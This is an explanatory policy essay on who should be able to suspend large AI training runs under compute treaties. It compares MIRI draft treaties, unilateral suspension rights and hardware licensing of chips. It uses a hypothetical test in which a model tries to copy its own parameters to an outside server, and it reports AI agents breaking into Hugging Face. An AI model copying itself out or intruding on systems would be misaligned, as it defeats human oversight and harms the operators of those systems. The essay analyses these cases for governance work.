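# Who Should Hold the Power to Suspend AI Training Runs in Compute Agreements

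## What it means to suspend a training run, and where matters stand

A compute agreement limits, licenses or monitors the training of artificial intelligence (AI) according to how much computation it uses. It may be a treaty between states or a scheme within one country. Researchers have drafted several such treaties, but as of December 2026 no such agreement between states appears to be in force. An agreement that licenses large training runs has to name who can permit a run to begin and who can stop it later if a test goes badly or an inspector finds a breach. These need not be the same person or body.

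Barnett and Scher (2025) raised the matter in a list of open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, for decades if need be. They leave open who that authority should be, giving the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as examples. They also ask how to balance the harm from false alarms against the harm from failing to act in time. Suspending one run is a far smaller act than a worldwide halt, but it raises the same two questions.

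### Training runs and the computation they use

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or changes them. In the first and longest stage, a computer feeds the model a great many batches of text. For each batch, it compares the model's prediction of each next token (a fragment of a word) with the token that actually follows, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further, for instance by setting it tasks and rewarding success. This also changes the parameters, so it counts as a training run too.

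The usual measure of size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. For the first stage there is a simple rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to work out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 16,000 chips that each sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of that size takes about ten weeks, which is long enough for somebody to test the partly trained model and become alarmed by the results.

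A training run is physically easy to stop. Developers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, so an operator can halt the job and later restart it from the last copy with little work lost. The drawbacks are delay and idle hardware. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, 16,000 idle chips cost about $770,000 a day, less whatever the owner earns by giving them other work. A checkpoint is also a usable model, so an order that covers only training leaves the developer free to run it. This is one reason Barnett and Scher want a halt to be able to cover deployment too.

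Computation is easier to regulate than data or methods. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or an algorithm, but advanced chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, and a large run needs thousands of them in buildings that use conspicuous amounts of electricity. Barnett and Scher call access to these chips a key lever for governing AI. They also concede that the same hardware has many harmless uses, and that an outsider may struggle to tell a dangerous job from a benign one.

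A developer can estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it begins, which makes FLOP convenient for setting a legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold brings duties of care and disclosure, but neither law requires a developer to get permission to train.

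A compute agreement could go further and set two thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that runs below 10²⁴ FLOP are unrestricted, runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ need approval and supervision, and anything larger is forbidden. Llama 3.1 would have needed approval, and a run ten times its size would have been illegal. Suspension, as used here, applies only to runs in the middle band, because only they have an approval to interrupt. Shutting down a forbidden run is enforcement against a breach of the agreement.

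FLOP measures the size of a training run, which is a rough guide to its danger. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes more permissive each year unless somebody lowers it. A short extra run on a finished model may add a dangerous skill for a tiny fraction of the original computation, and a rule that counts each run separately would miss it. Barnett and Scher list the viability of compute governance itself among the things that still need research. The weaknesses of thresholds are a large part of the case for a suspension power, which lets somebody act on what a model turns out to do rather than on a number the developer knows in advance.

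### Five powers over a run

Talk of "control" over training tends to run together five different powers. They differ most sharply in what happens when everybody does nothing.

| Power | What it does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Permits a run to begin | The run does not start |
| Suspension | Stops an approved run for a time | The run continues |
| Revocation | Withdraws the approval for good | The approval stands, even if the run is paused |
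| Resumption | Lets a suspended run continue | Depends on whether the suspension lapses by itself |
| Withdrawal | Takes a party out of the agreement | The party remains bound |

The right-hand column shows who must make the case at each stage. The developer must show that a run is acceptable before it is approved, but once the run is under way, the burden falls on whoever wants to stop it.

Resumption is the easiest of the five to forget, but a careless rule for it can turn a temporary suspension into a revocation that nobody decided on. This can happen if an order lasts until every party agrees to lift it, because a single suspicious party can then block the run indefinitely. If the order instead lapses after thirty days unless the holder of the power renews it, the holder has to keep justifying it.

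A state that can withdraw from the agreement at short notice can also free its developers from a stop it dislikes, but only by giving up the whole agreement. A state that cannot get a dangerous run stopped may also threaten to withdraw.

### One run, two states

Suppose states A and B have agreed that any run above 10²⁴ FLOP in either country needs the consent of both. A developer in A applies for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and both governments consent. Six weeks in, the developer tests a checkpoint, and the model tries to copy its own parameters to an outside server. B's officials take this as evidence that the finished model would escape human control. A's officials blame a badly built test whose instructions strongly encouraged the copying. Either reading could be right, and the run has a month left.

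The same approval procedure can be combined with different rules for suspension, and what happens next depends on which rule applies. If suspension also needs the consent of both states, A can refuse and the run finishes. If either state may suspend, B can stop the run that afternoon. If only the state where the chips are located may do so, B can protest and wait.

Calling both powers a "veto" obscures this difference. B's veto at the start restrained training, because no run could begin without B's consent, whereas a rule of joint consent for stopping gives A a veto that protects training. A negotiator who asks for a veto over training runs has therefore not made clear whether she wants the power to prevent them or to keep them going. Requiring consensus for all decisions is not neutral, since it makes a run hard to start and then hard to stop.

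Now suppose B has the right to suspend, and the model passes after the developer repairs the test. If training can resume only with B's consent, B can keep refusing, perhaps because it still doubts the test or because its own developers are catching up. A will suspect the second motive whether or not it is the real one. If B's order expires automatically, B has to find new evidence to keep the run suspended, and may not find it in time even if its original fear was correct.

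There are four main candidates for the power to suspend a training run. Some draft treaties would give it to a technical body, the international staff created to review and monitor runs. Each major power could instead hold a unilateral suspension right, which would let it stop the other's run without anyone else's consent. The government of the country where the run takes place could keep the decision, bound only by its promises to other governments. Or the developer could decide, with or without evaluators inside the company. The company pauses of 2026 and the voluntary White House accord of September leave the decision with the developer.

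### Where matters stand in December 2026

The United States and China, home to the leading developers, now hold official talks on AI. They have announced no limit on training.

Some people in Washington had hoped the agenda would include the speed of AI development. The fullest argument for this was *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Center for American Progress published before the first session. It proposed an emergency line for AI, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" and a working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions to slow development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had already dismissed a pause on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank saw a possible opening in this, because his objection depended on what China would do, but it acknowledged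 that Chinese cooperation might change nothing.

In a post that observers took for Beijing's terms, Chinese state television set two conditions for talks on rules: a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition, and proof that any rules also bind American companies. The first condition would complicate any suspension clause, because a state whose run has been stopped has a strong incentive to say that its rival acted to win the race.

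The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September during a round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal mechanism, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents, the Hong Kong business daily 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Presidents Trump and Xi then endorsed the arrangement at their summit. The American name for it, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", comes from the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The emergency line lets one government warn the other, but it gives neither the right to suspend a training run.

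Bessent put the responsibility for slowing down on developers. He blamed OpenAI's management for the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 信報 quotes him as saying that laboratories must answer for their own acts and can slow their research at any time. His interview remark is hardly a negotiating position, but it is the closest thing in the public record of the talks to a statement of who should hold the power to suspend training runs.

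The two sides later set the next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. No account of the session's outcome seems to have appeared by early December.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but names no limit on military systems.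 Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The understanding concerns the use of finished systems, so a state could comply with it fully while training models of any size.

Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The most capable Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is still the H200, a second-tier product, and Bessent said few orders were coming in. The new rules also stop Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in third countries' data centres. They have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models, according to the 4 December Gulf News article *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

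Chip controls are the closest thing either state has to leverage over the other's training, but they are a poor substitute for a suspension right. Washington imposes them without Beijing's consent, and bases them on who the customer is rather than on a model's test results. Their reach may also shrink, because American licensing officers cannot interrupt a run on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News.

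The American government has also intervened at home at the point of release. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models and says that export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. This power to halt releases applies to finished products and exempts Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Extending it to training by treaty would go against President Trump's stated views. VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

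He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, so a dispute over rare earths or tariffs could end it before anyone has proposed a limit on training.

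## An international body orders the stop

When the model in state A tried to copy itself, each government had an interest in interpreting the test its own way. One option is to give the suspension power to a technical body, instead of either government, and have its staff answer to the agreement's members collectively. Several published drafts do this, though they differ considerably in how far the body can act alone.

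### The case for a technical body

Whether the copying attempt matters depends largely on how often other models of that size do the same thing under the same instructions, and on whether the behaviour disappears once the developer repairs the test. Neither government has these facts, and each regulator sees only its own country's developers. A body that supervises every approved run in both countries can apply the same test to all of them and compare the results.

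An international body could also see more of each run. A developer has good reason to hide its training code and checkpoints from a foreign government, which might pass them to a competitor, but less reason to hide them from inspectors who must keep every party's secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, already works this way, and its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets learned on the job. An outsider without such access has to judge a run from its electricity use and whatever the developer chooses to publish.

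Perhaps the best argument for an international body is that it can stop all similar runs at once. Suppose the problem lies in a training method that six laboratories in four countries are using. If one government stops the laboratory on its own territory, that laboratory falls behind while the other five carry on. An order from a body with authority over all six gives none of them a lead, so nobody has much reason to suspect that a rival arranged it.

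A stop ordered by an international body is also easier for a government to accept. State A's leaders would find it humiliating to halt a national project because State B told them to, and they would suspect B's motives even when B was sincere. A technical body has to keep working with both states, and it loses standing with either one if it seems to favour the other.

Specialists can establish what a model does in a test, but how much risk to run is a political choice. If the evidence leaves a one in twenty chance that the finished model would escape control, technical skill can't settle whether that is too high. A technical body with the power to suspend training would be making that choice on behalf of governments, which is one reason governments may want to keep some control over the decision.

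### Two drafts from the same institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, has drafted two agreements that include such a body. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a revised text within a longer report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe, which could take decades.

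Both drafts forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. They leave runs below 10²² FLOP unregulated. The body supervises runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so these are the runs it could suspend. They are small by current standards. Training Llama 3.1 took 38 times the upper limit, and sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, can reach the lower limit in roughly a week.

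For a run in the supervised band, the rules compare as follows.

| Question | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the Executive Council? | 15 states, ten of them elected | The United States and China at first |
| Who approves the run? | The new agency | US and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| What does silence mean? | Approval after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | No approval |
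| Who orders a pause? | The agency | The technical body |
| Who can overturn the pause? | Probably a majority of the Council | On its face, either Council member |
| Who lets the run resume? | The agency | The technical body |
| Who sees the developer's data? | The agency, which shares it only after finding a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |

Under the September draft, a state reports a training run before it begins and provides the training code and an estimate of the FLOP. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may start. The agency can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time, and Article IV of the treaty puts no limit on such extensions. A state that finds the delay excessive can appeal to the agency's director or to the Executive Council. The rule protects a developer if the agency fails to respond, but much less if the agency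 keeps extending its review.

The November draft reverses the default by requiring approval before training begins. Inspectors from the United States and China, both physically present at the data centre, must each approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on the technical body's list of approved methods. The technical body can also deny a run if the developer does not give the body's staff enough access to the data.

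The pause clause is nearly the same in both drafts. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body may pause one run or a class of runs until it considers it safe to proceed. Neither draft defines "worrisome" or sets an end date for the pause. In the example of A and B, a single copying attempt in a doubtful test would probably justify an order, and the developer would then have to satisfy the same officials who issued it.

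It is less clear who inside the September agency would sign the order, because the pause clause names only the agency. The agency has three parts: a conference of all member states, a 15-member Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. If the Director-General can act alone, an order could go out within the hour. If the Council has to act, it decides by majority, with one vote per member and a quorum of two thirds. That means eight votes when all 15 members are present, but it could mean six with the minimum of ten, depending on whether the treaty counts a majority of all members or of those present.

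No state has a veto in the September Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council get guaranteed seats, but each has only one vote. If the agency paused an American run and the whole Council met to review the order, the United States would need the votes of seven other states to overturn it. This comes close to purely international control, an idea that goes back at least to the Baruch Plan of 1946 for atomic energy. It is hard to imagine the US Senate or the Chinese leadership agreeing to it.

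In the November draft, only the technical body can order the pause. The clause on the American and Chinese inspectors covers only the start of training, and they cannot withdraw an approval. B's inspector could have blocked the start of A's run for almost any reason. Six weeks later, when a model is trying to copy itself, B can only raise its concerns with the technical body.

The November draft also drops much of the secrecy that makes a technical body attractive. The September agency keeps what it learns about a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation, but the November body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing so that each can check compliance independently. On a plain reading, this includes the checkpoints that developers must hand over on request. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement describes the details of the body's own model tests as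 secret by default. A final text would have to reconcile the two rules, and developers would want to know which one applied to their checkpoints.

Neither pause clause has its own appeal process. A state that objects to a pause must use the general dispute procedure, which MIRI modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the *Tentative Draft*, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, after which the complaining state can turn to the Executive Council. This procedure assumes that one state is complaining about another, so it is poorly suited to a complaint against the technical body, where there is no other state to answer. A Council made up of the United States and China also cannot be neutral in a dispute between them, although MIRI's November version describes it as a possible neutral arbitrator.

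### Can a state cancel the pause of its own run?

Article IV of the November draft lets the technical body pause a run, but Article III gives each member of the Executive Council a veto over the body's decisions. Neither article makes an exception for a member whose own run is at stake. If the body paused a run in Shanghai, the draft as written would let China veto the order the same day and training could continue.

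The Council's veto under Article III covers the technical body's decisions in general, and an order to pause is surely a decision. A lawyer for the United States could make a weak argument that the drafters meant pauses to stand, because the article that creates the pause says the Council may veto exemptions from the training limits but doesn't mention a veto over pauses.

The authors clearly intended the general veto. They explain in their commentary that the technical body can decide quickly because any Council member can then overturn its decision. The commentary does not discuss a state that cancels a pause on its own territory. The authors may have accepted this possibility to get two great powers to sign, or they may have overlooked it. The second explanation is quite possible, since the drafters warn in the *Tentative Draft*, the source of much of the November text, that they are not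 policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

Nothing published in 2026 closes the gap. MIRI's May summary lists the powers to pause and to veto in neighbouring paragraphs without limiting either. The version by Scher and colleagues in the 2026 proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI keeps the two-member Council and refers readers to the full report for the articles.

A Council member can also veto the end of a pause, which otherwise comes when the technical body considers the run safe. If China let the pause stand and the body later cleared the run, the United States could veto the clearance. China might then veto the original pause, since the draft sets no deadline for a veto. The draft has no rule for which veto would prevail. Two governments on bad terms could reach this impasse within a week of the first alarming test.

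Still, cancelling a pause would have consequences. The United States would have the same monitoring data as the technical body, so it would know exactly what China had chosen to ignore. It could also retaliate by withholding the signature that the approval rule requires before any further Chinese run in the supervised band can start. A state that expects to apply for many more runs has good reason to accept a pause on the current one. That reason is weakest when the state believes the current run will give it a decisive lead, which is also when its rival most wants the run stopped.

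The gap matters more when the agreement permits larger runs. MIRI relies mainly on its ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and with 2025 algorithms, a run below that limit was unlikely to have major consequences. The pause is a backstop in case a small model turns out surprisingly capable. An agreement that licensed runs of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would depend far more on its suspension clause, and copying MIRI's wording would let the states hosting the largest runs decide whether to suspend them.

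The obvious repair is to bar a Council member from vetoing a pause on its own territory, but with only two members, this would in effect give the technical body the final decision on both countries' runs. Only the United States could veto a pause in Shanghai, for example, and it would rarely want to. The repair would therefore bring back the main political difficulty of the September draft.

### Other designs

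*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a treaty that bans the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Applying the cap requires no judgement about whether a particular model is behaving badly. The treaty also commits the parties to prepare and rehearse emergency plans, and to negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce it. Those negotiations would settle the agency's voting rule and whether its orders could be appealed.

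This has the advantage of putting the easier promise first, since states might agree on a cap long before they agree on a council. But a cap alone would not help A and B, whose run was within the limit. They would need the agency, and by then they would be poorly placed to negotiate its powers.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose something closer to a licensing system in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Britain and the United States each set up such an institute in 2023.

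Giving the power to a body made up of existing institutes would save years, because their staff already know how to test a frontier model. But each institute belongs to a government, so national rivalry would return. The voting rule would determine how much power each government had. If one institute's finding were enough for a pause, every member state would have something like a unilateral right to suspend runs. If all had to agree, the institute in the developer's own country could block a pause. A majority vote would resemble the September draft, with institutes in place of ambassadors. An appeal would raise a similar problem, because the government a developer would naturally turn to also employs one of the judges. The network of institutes that governments formed in 2024 did not include China, so it could not have settled a dispute between the two leading powers under any voting rule.

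Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency, modeled on the IAEA, with authority over limits on computation. The agency would agree on the limits with the signatory states, and the limits would then have legal force in each country. The agency could lower them later to make up for better algorithms. Operators of large computing sites would report their use to both a national agency and the international one. A developer that ignored a limit would be breaking its own country's law and would face that country's courts. An order to pause could work the same way if states wrote it into domestic law in advance.

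### Objections and replies

An international body has no police, so if a developer ignores its order, it can only ask the host government to act, which may have wanted the run to continue. According to MIRI's announcement of the report, monitoring and enforcement would rely on existing state assets and legal frameworks. Both drafts list measures that states may take against each other, beginning with trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they permit cyber operations and military strikes on data centres against anyone trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement.

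These measures are far removed from a disputed pause of a mid-sized run. The Executive Council can call for sanctions or require a state to give up hardware, but in the November draft it acts by consensus, so the offending state can apparently block the finding against itself. The body can contribute an official statement that a state is defying a lawful order. This might make it easier for other governments to justify sanctions, though they would still have to impose them themselves.

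MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that states would enforce the agreement because they feared the same thing. It compares the proposal to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, or the truce between Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. Fear of a common enemy made these partners cooperate without trusting each other. The comparison explains reasonably well why two rivals might sign an agreement, but it is less useful for explaining why they would accept a suspension. Britain and the Soviet Union agreed that Germany was attacking, whereas a state that objects when a technical body pauses its training run is disputing that the threat exists. MIRI describes, as a plausible setting for the agreement, a world in which one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would be fatal and the other, which is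 the one most likely to veto a pause, merely has serious doubts.

An international body may also act too slowly. On the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1, a run at MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 43 hours. On 1,000 such chips it would take about a month. The September Council tries for consensus for 24 hours before it votes, so at most about 19 hours of the shorter run would be left to suspend. That run could also finish before a complaint under the dispute procedure received its first explanation.

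Both drafts address this by letting the body order a pause first and leaving governments to dispute it afterwards. Under both, the Director-General can also change the FLOP thresholds immediately in an emergency and needs the Council's approval only after thirty days. Scher and colleagues also defend the small Council, arguing that an agreement stays responsive when few parties have to consent to a change. They seem right about speed, since a 15-member Council with elected seats would be slower, and one that worked like the UN Security Council could easily deadlock. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* raises the same concern about a different proposal, a joint project to build human-level AI. It favours a smaller coalition over a UN-run project partly because the coalition would be less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council, but admits that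 the coalition would also be less legitimate.

Governments or companies might also capture the body. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can dismiss the holder early. In the September draft, appointment and dismissal each need two thirds of the vote, so a single angry state can do little. The November draft instead requires the agreement of both powers on the Council. Neither can alone dismiss a director who has paused one of its runs, but either can refuse a second term, so a director in the fourth year of office might hesitate to order a pause. The two powers also fund the body between them, and Washington could put effective pressure on it by paying late.

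Companies would also influence the body, because it has to recruit from the people it supervises. MIRI's drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and few people elsewhere could judge a training run from its code. Many inspectors would be former employees of these companies, and some would hope to return.

The drafts do even less to address the opposite danger, that officials will order a pause wrongly and leave it in place. Officials whose whole task is to prevent a catastrophe will be blamed for failing to stop a dangerous run, while others bear the harm of a wrongful stop. With no definition of "worrisome", no expiry date and no specific appeal, they would have little reason to lift a pause. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian abuse and could leak sensitive information, but reply that a race to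 superintelligence is worse on both counts or dangerous enough to outweigh them. This may be a fair defence of the agreement as a whole, but it does not justify a pause clause without an appeal, since adding one would not restart the race.

The last objection is that two countries would run everything. Under the November draft, a French laboratory needs an American and a Chinese signature before it can train a model in the supervised band. The United States and China can each cancel a pause that the technical body orders on their own soil, but France cannot. France also cannot leave quickly, because withdrawal takes twelve months' notice. One of the main reasons for having a technical body was to apply one standard to all countries, and this arrangement does not do that.

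Scher and colleagues answer that decision-making power must reflect who leads in AI, and that no agreement can work without both countries. Other states would receive security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and the Council could admit more members over time. The September draft shows what a more representative council might look like, but it probably requires too much of the two states whose consent matters most. Enlarging the November Council would be fairer to France, but it would weaken the pause. Each member can veto any decision of the technical body, wherever the run takes place, so on a Council of five, any of five governments could restart a run that the body had stopped.

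## Either major power can stop the other's run

A unilateral suspension right gives the technical body no role. In the example of A and B, B's government could stop A's run based on its own interpretation of the copying attempt, and A's government could do the same to a run in B.

### Why a state would want this right

B can stop A's run without persuading anyone first. This helps when the evidence is ambiguous, because officials could argue over a single odd test result until the run was finished. It also helps when the evidence is secret. If B learned of the copying attempt from a spy in A's laboratory, it could not explain this to an international panel without losing the spy.

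The right to stop a run also makes it easier to approve one. The American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's November draft cannot stop a run once they have approved it, so an inspector with doubts has good reason to refuse. An inspector whose government could stop the run in week six can let it begin and wait for the test results. A country that needs approval for many runs might therefore gain by letting its rival interrupt them.

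Neither power would accept a right that only the other held. If both hold it, each gives up some control over its own training in exchange for some control over the other's, and if one abuses the right, the other can respond by stopping its runs. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Even a government that agrees has to worry that the other does not, and a right to stop the other's runs gives it some protection.

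States that fear a rival's AI project can also try to sabotage it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a standoff in which each power deters the others from seeking dominance by threatening to wreck the attempt. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, present a mutual veto over AI computing as a less volatile version of the same idea. They don't expect states to use the veto often, but they expect it to give the lagging country some leverage, which it could use to press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

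That is a candid account of why a lagging state would want the right to stop a run. It should worry a leading state, because a state that threatens to stop a run unless it gets a share of the technology is bargaining, whatever the safety tests show.

### A legal right and a technical one

If the right is purely legal, B sends A a notice and A's government must order the developer to stop. A needs a domestic law that lets it give this order based only on B's notice. Otherwise the developer could challenge the order in court and keep training while the case was heard.

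B then has to check that the run has stopped. It can't tell from the building's electricity use, because the owner may have given the chips other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) surveys ways to check, such as re-running a workload to confirm that the chips did what their owner claimed. If A ignores the notice, B can protest, retaliate or leave the agreement.

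If the right is technical, A's chips need something from B to keep working, and B stops A's run by withholding it. A's government receives no order that it could refuse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes this as a world in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. He hopes for this world but plans for a worse one, in which no signatory can halt another's development and states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

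Two governments could agree at any time to give each other a legal right to stop the other's training runs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave individual parties a comparable power to bring back UN sanctions. A technical ability to stop runs would require new or altered hardware in most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### How a licence stops a chip

Designers make stopping the default and require an operating licence to continue, which is a short digital message that lets a chip work until a certain date. If B instead had to send a message to switch the chips off, A could block it by disconnecting the data centre from the outside world.

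Aarne and Petrie's report is the last of three commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the general design, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. The two main parts are a guarantee processor, a small security chip that controls what the AI chip may do, and a secure enclosure that protects both chips from tampering. These parts could support a shared licence.

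1. When the device is assembled, the manufacturer stores a public key in it for each state whose permission it will need. Each state keeps a matching private key secret. Only the private key can produce that state's signature, but any chip with the public key can check it.
2. Before the current licence expires, the operator asks for a new one, and each state decides whether to sign.
3. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and compares the expiry date with its own clock. If everything is in order, the AI chip carries on.
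4. If a required signature is missing, the chip works until the old licence runs out. It then locks, or falls back to a restricted mode.

When the chip needs every signature to run, B can stop it by declining to sign. B doesn't need to enter the building or get cooperation from A's police or courts.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a stop takes effect. Aarne and Petrie give their most detailed signature rules for updates to a chip's software, which expire in the same way, and suggest a life of about three months. That would be too slow for a suspension. If A's run has 30 days left when B becomes alarmed, and the chips all renewed their 90-day licences at the same unknown time, the licences have only a one in three chance of lapsing before the run ends. Seven-day licences would lapse with at least 23 days of the run left, but a week-long failure in the office that signs them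 would shut down every chip that depended on it.

A licence can also expire after a set number of calculations instead of a set number of days. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* describes a proposal for this from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, called "offline licensing". A chip running continuously at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would use up a licence for 10²⁰ operations in just under three days. This removes the need for a clock that the owner can't tamper with. It also lets an owner stockpile permission, because an idle chip doesn't use up its licence.

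Both kinds of licence control individual chips, so to suspend one of A's training runs, B would have to find out which chips the run was using and refuse licences only for those. Aarne and Petrie also consider a veto over particular training runs, such as those that advance the frontier in some way, but they expect this to be harder to build. The guarantee processor would have to recognise such a run from the calculations alone, and the developer would have every reason to disguise it.

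### All the signatures, or only some

If the United States, China and a third party such as the European Union can all sign licences, the renewal rule determines who can stop a run in China.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop a Chinese run from outside |
|---|---|
| All three | The United States or the third party, acting alone |
| Any two | The United States and the third party, acting together |
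| Any one | Nobody, because China can sign for itself |

Each power can suspend the other's training run on its own only if one signature is enough. If suspension takes two of three signatures, Washington has to win over the third party, which would then hold the deciding vote in most disputes between the other two. With only two signers, a majority requires both, so the agreement must either let each power stop the other's runs or let each block the suspension of its own.

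In general, renewal requires k of n signatures, so a state can block it alone only if it controls at least n − k + 1 of them. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as n − k, which is one too few. They expect major powers to insist on a blocking share, because other states could otherwise combine against them, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only one country uses.

Requiring every signature has a serious drawback, since one signer can threaten the whole system by refusing to renew anything. Aarne and Petrie's basic design therefore requires every signer to approve a change to the software, but lets a smaller share, such as a majority, extend the life of the existing version. This is sensible for software updates, but it would abolish the unilateral right to stop a run if applied to operating licences, because the majority could keep the run going over B's objection.

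Aarne and Petrie also discuss the opposite choice of accepting the veto and letting every major power block AI development it considers too dangerous. This would be more tolerable if the veto covered only chips used for research and training, not chips that run finished products.

Their report presents the third rule in the table as a safeguard against abuse. If a licence from any one of several major states is enough, those states can disable a user's chips only if they all agree. This protects a company in a small country from pressure by a single great power. But it would also let A license its own run, so B could not use the rule to stop it.

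### What exists in 2026

Many of the components rely on existing technology. Governments and companies have used digital signatures for decades, and Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can issue signed statements about the software that controls them. Aarne and Petrie suggest open designs for security chips, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, as a possible starting point.

No AI chip on sale in December 2026 appears to need two governments' signatures to keep working. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, with offline licensing among its mechanisms. They concede that some of these mechanisms are not ready for use, particularly those that require hardware changes. Finke's 2026 assumption that signatories cannot halt each other's development still looks right.

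The hardest part is probably protecting the lock from the state that holds the chips. A's government would have them in its own buildings and could spend as much time and money as it chose trying to open them. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Commercial security chips face weaker attackers, and their makers are in a hurry to release products. Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version of their system could spread fairly quickly but that high confidence in it would take longer. They would still want random inspections, because they don't expect the enclosure to resist every attack at first.

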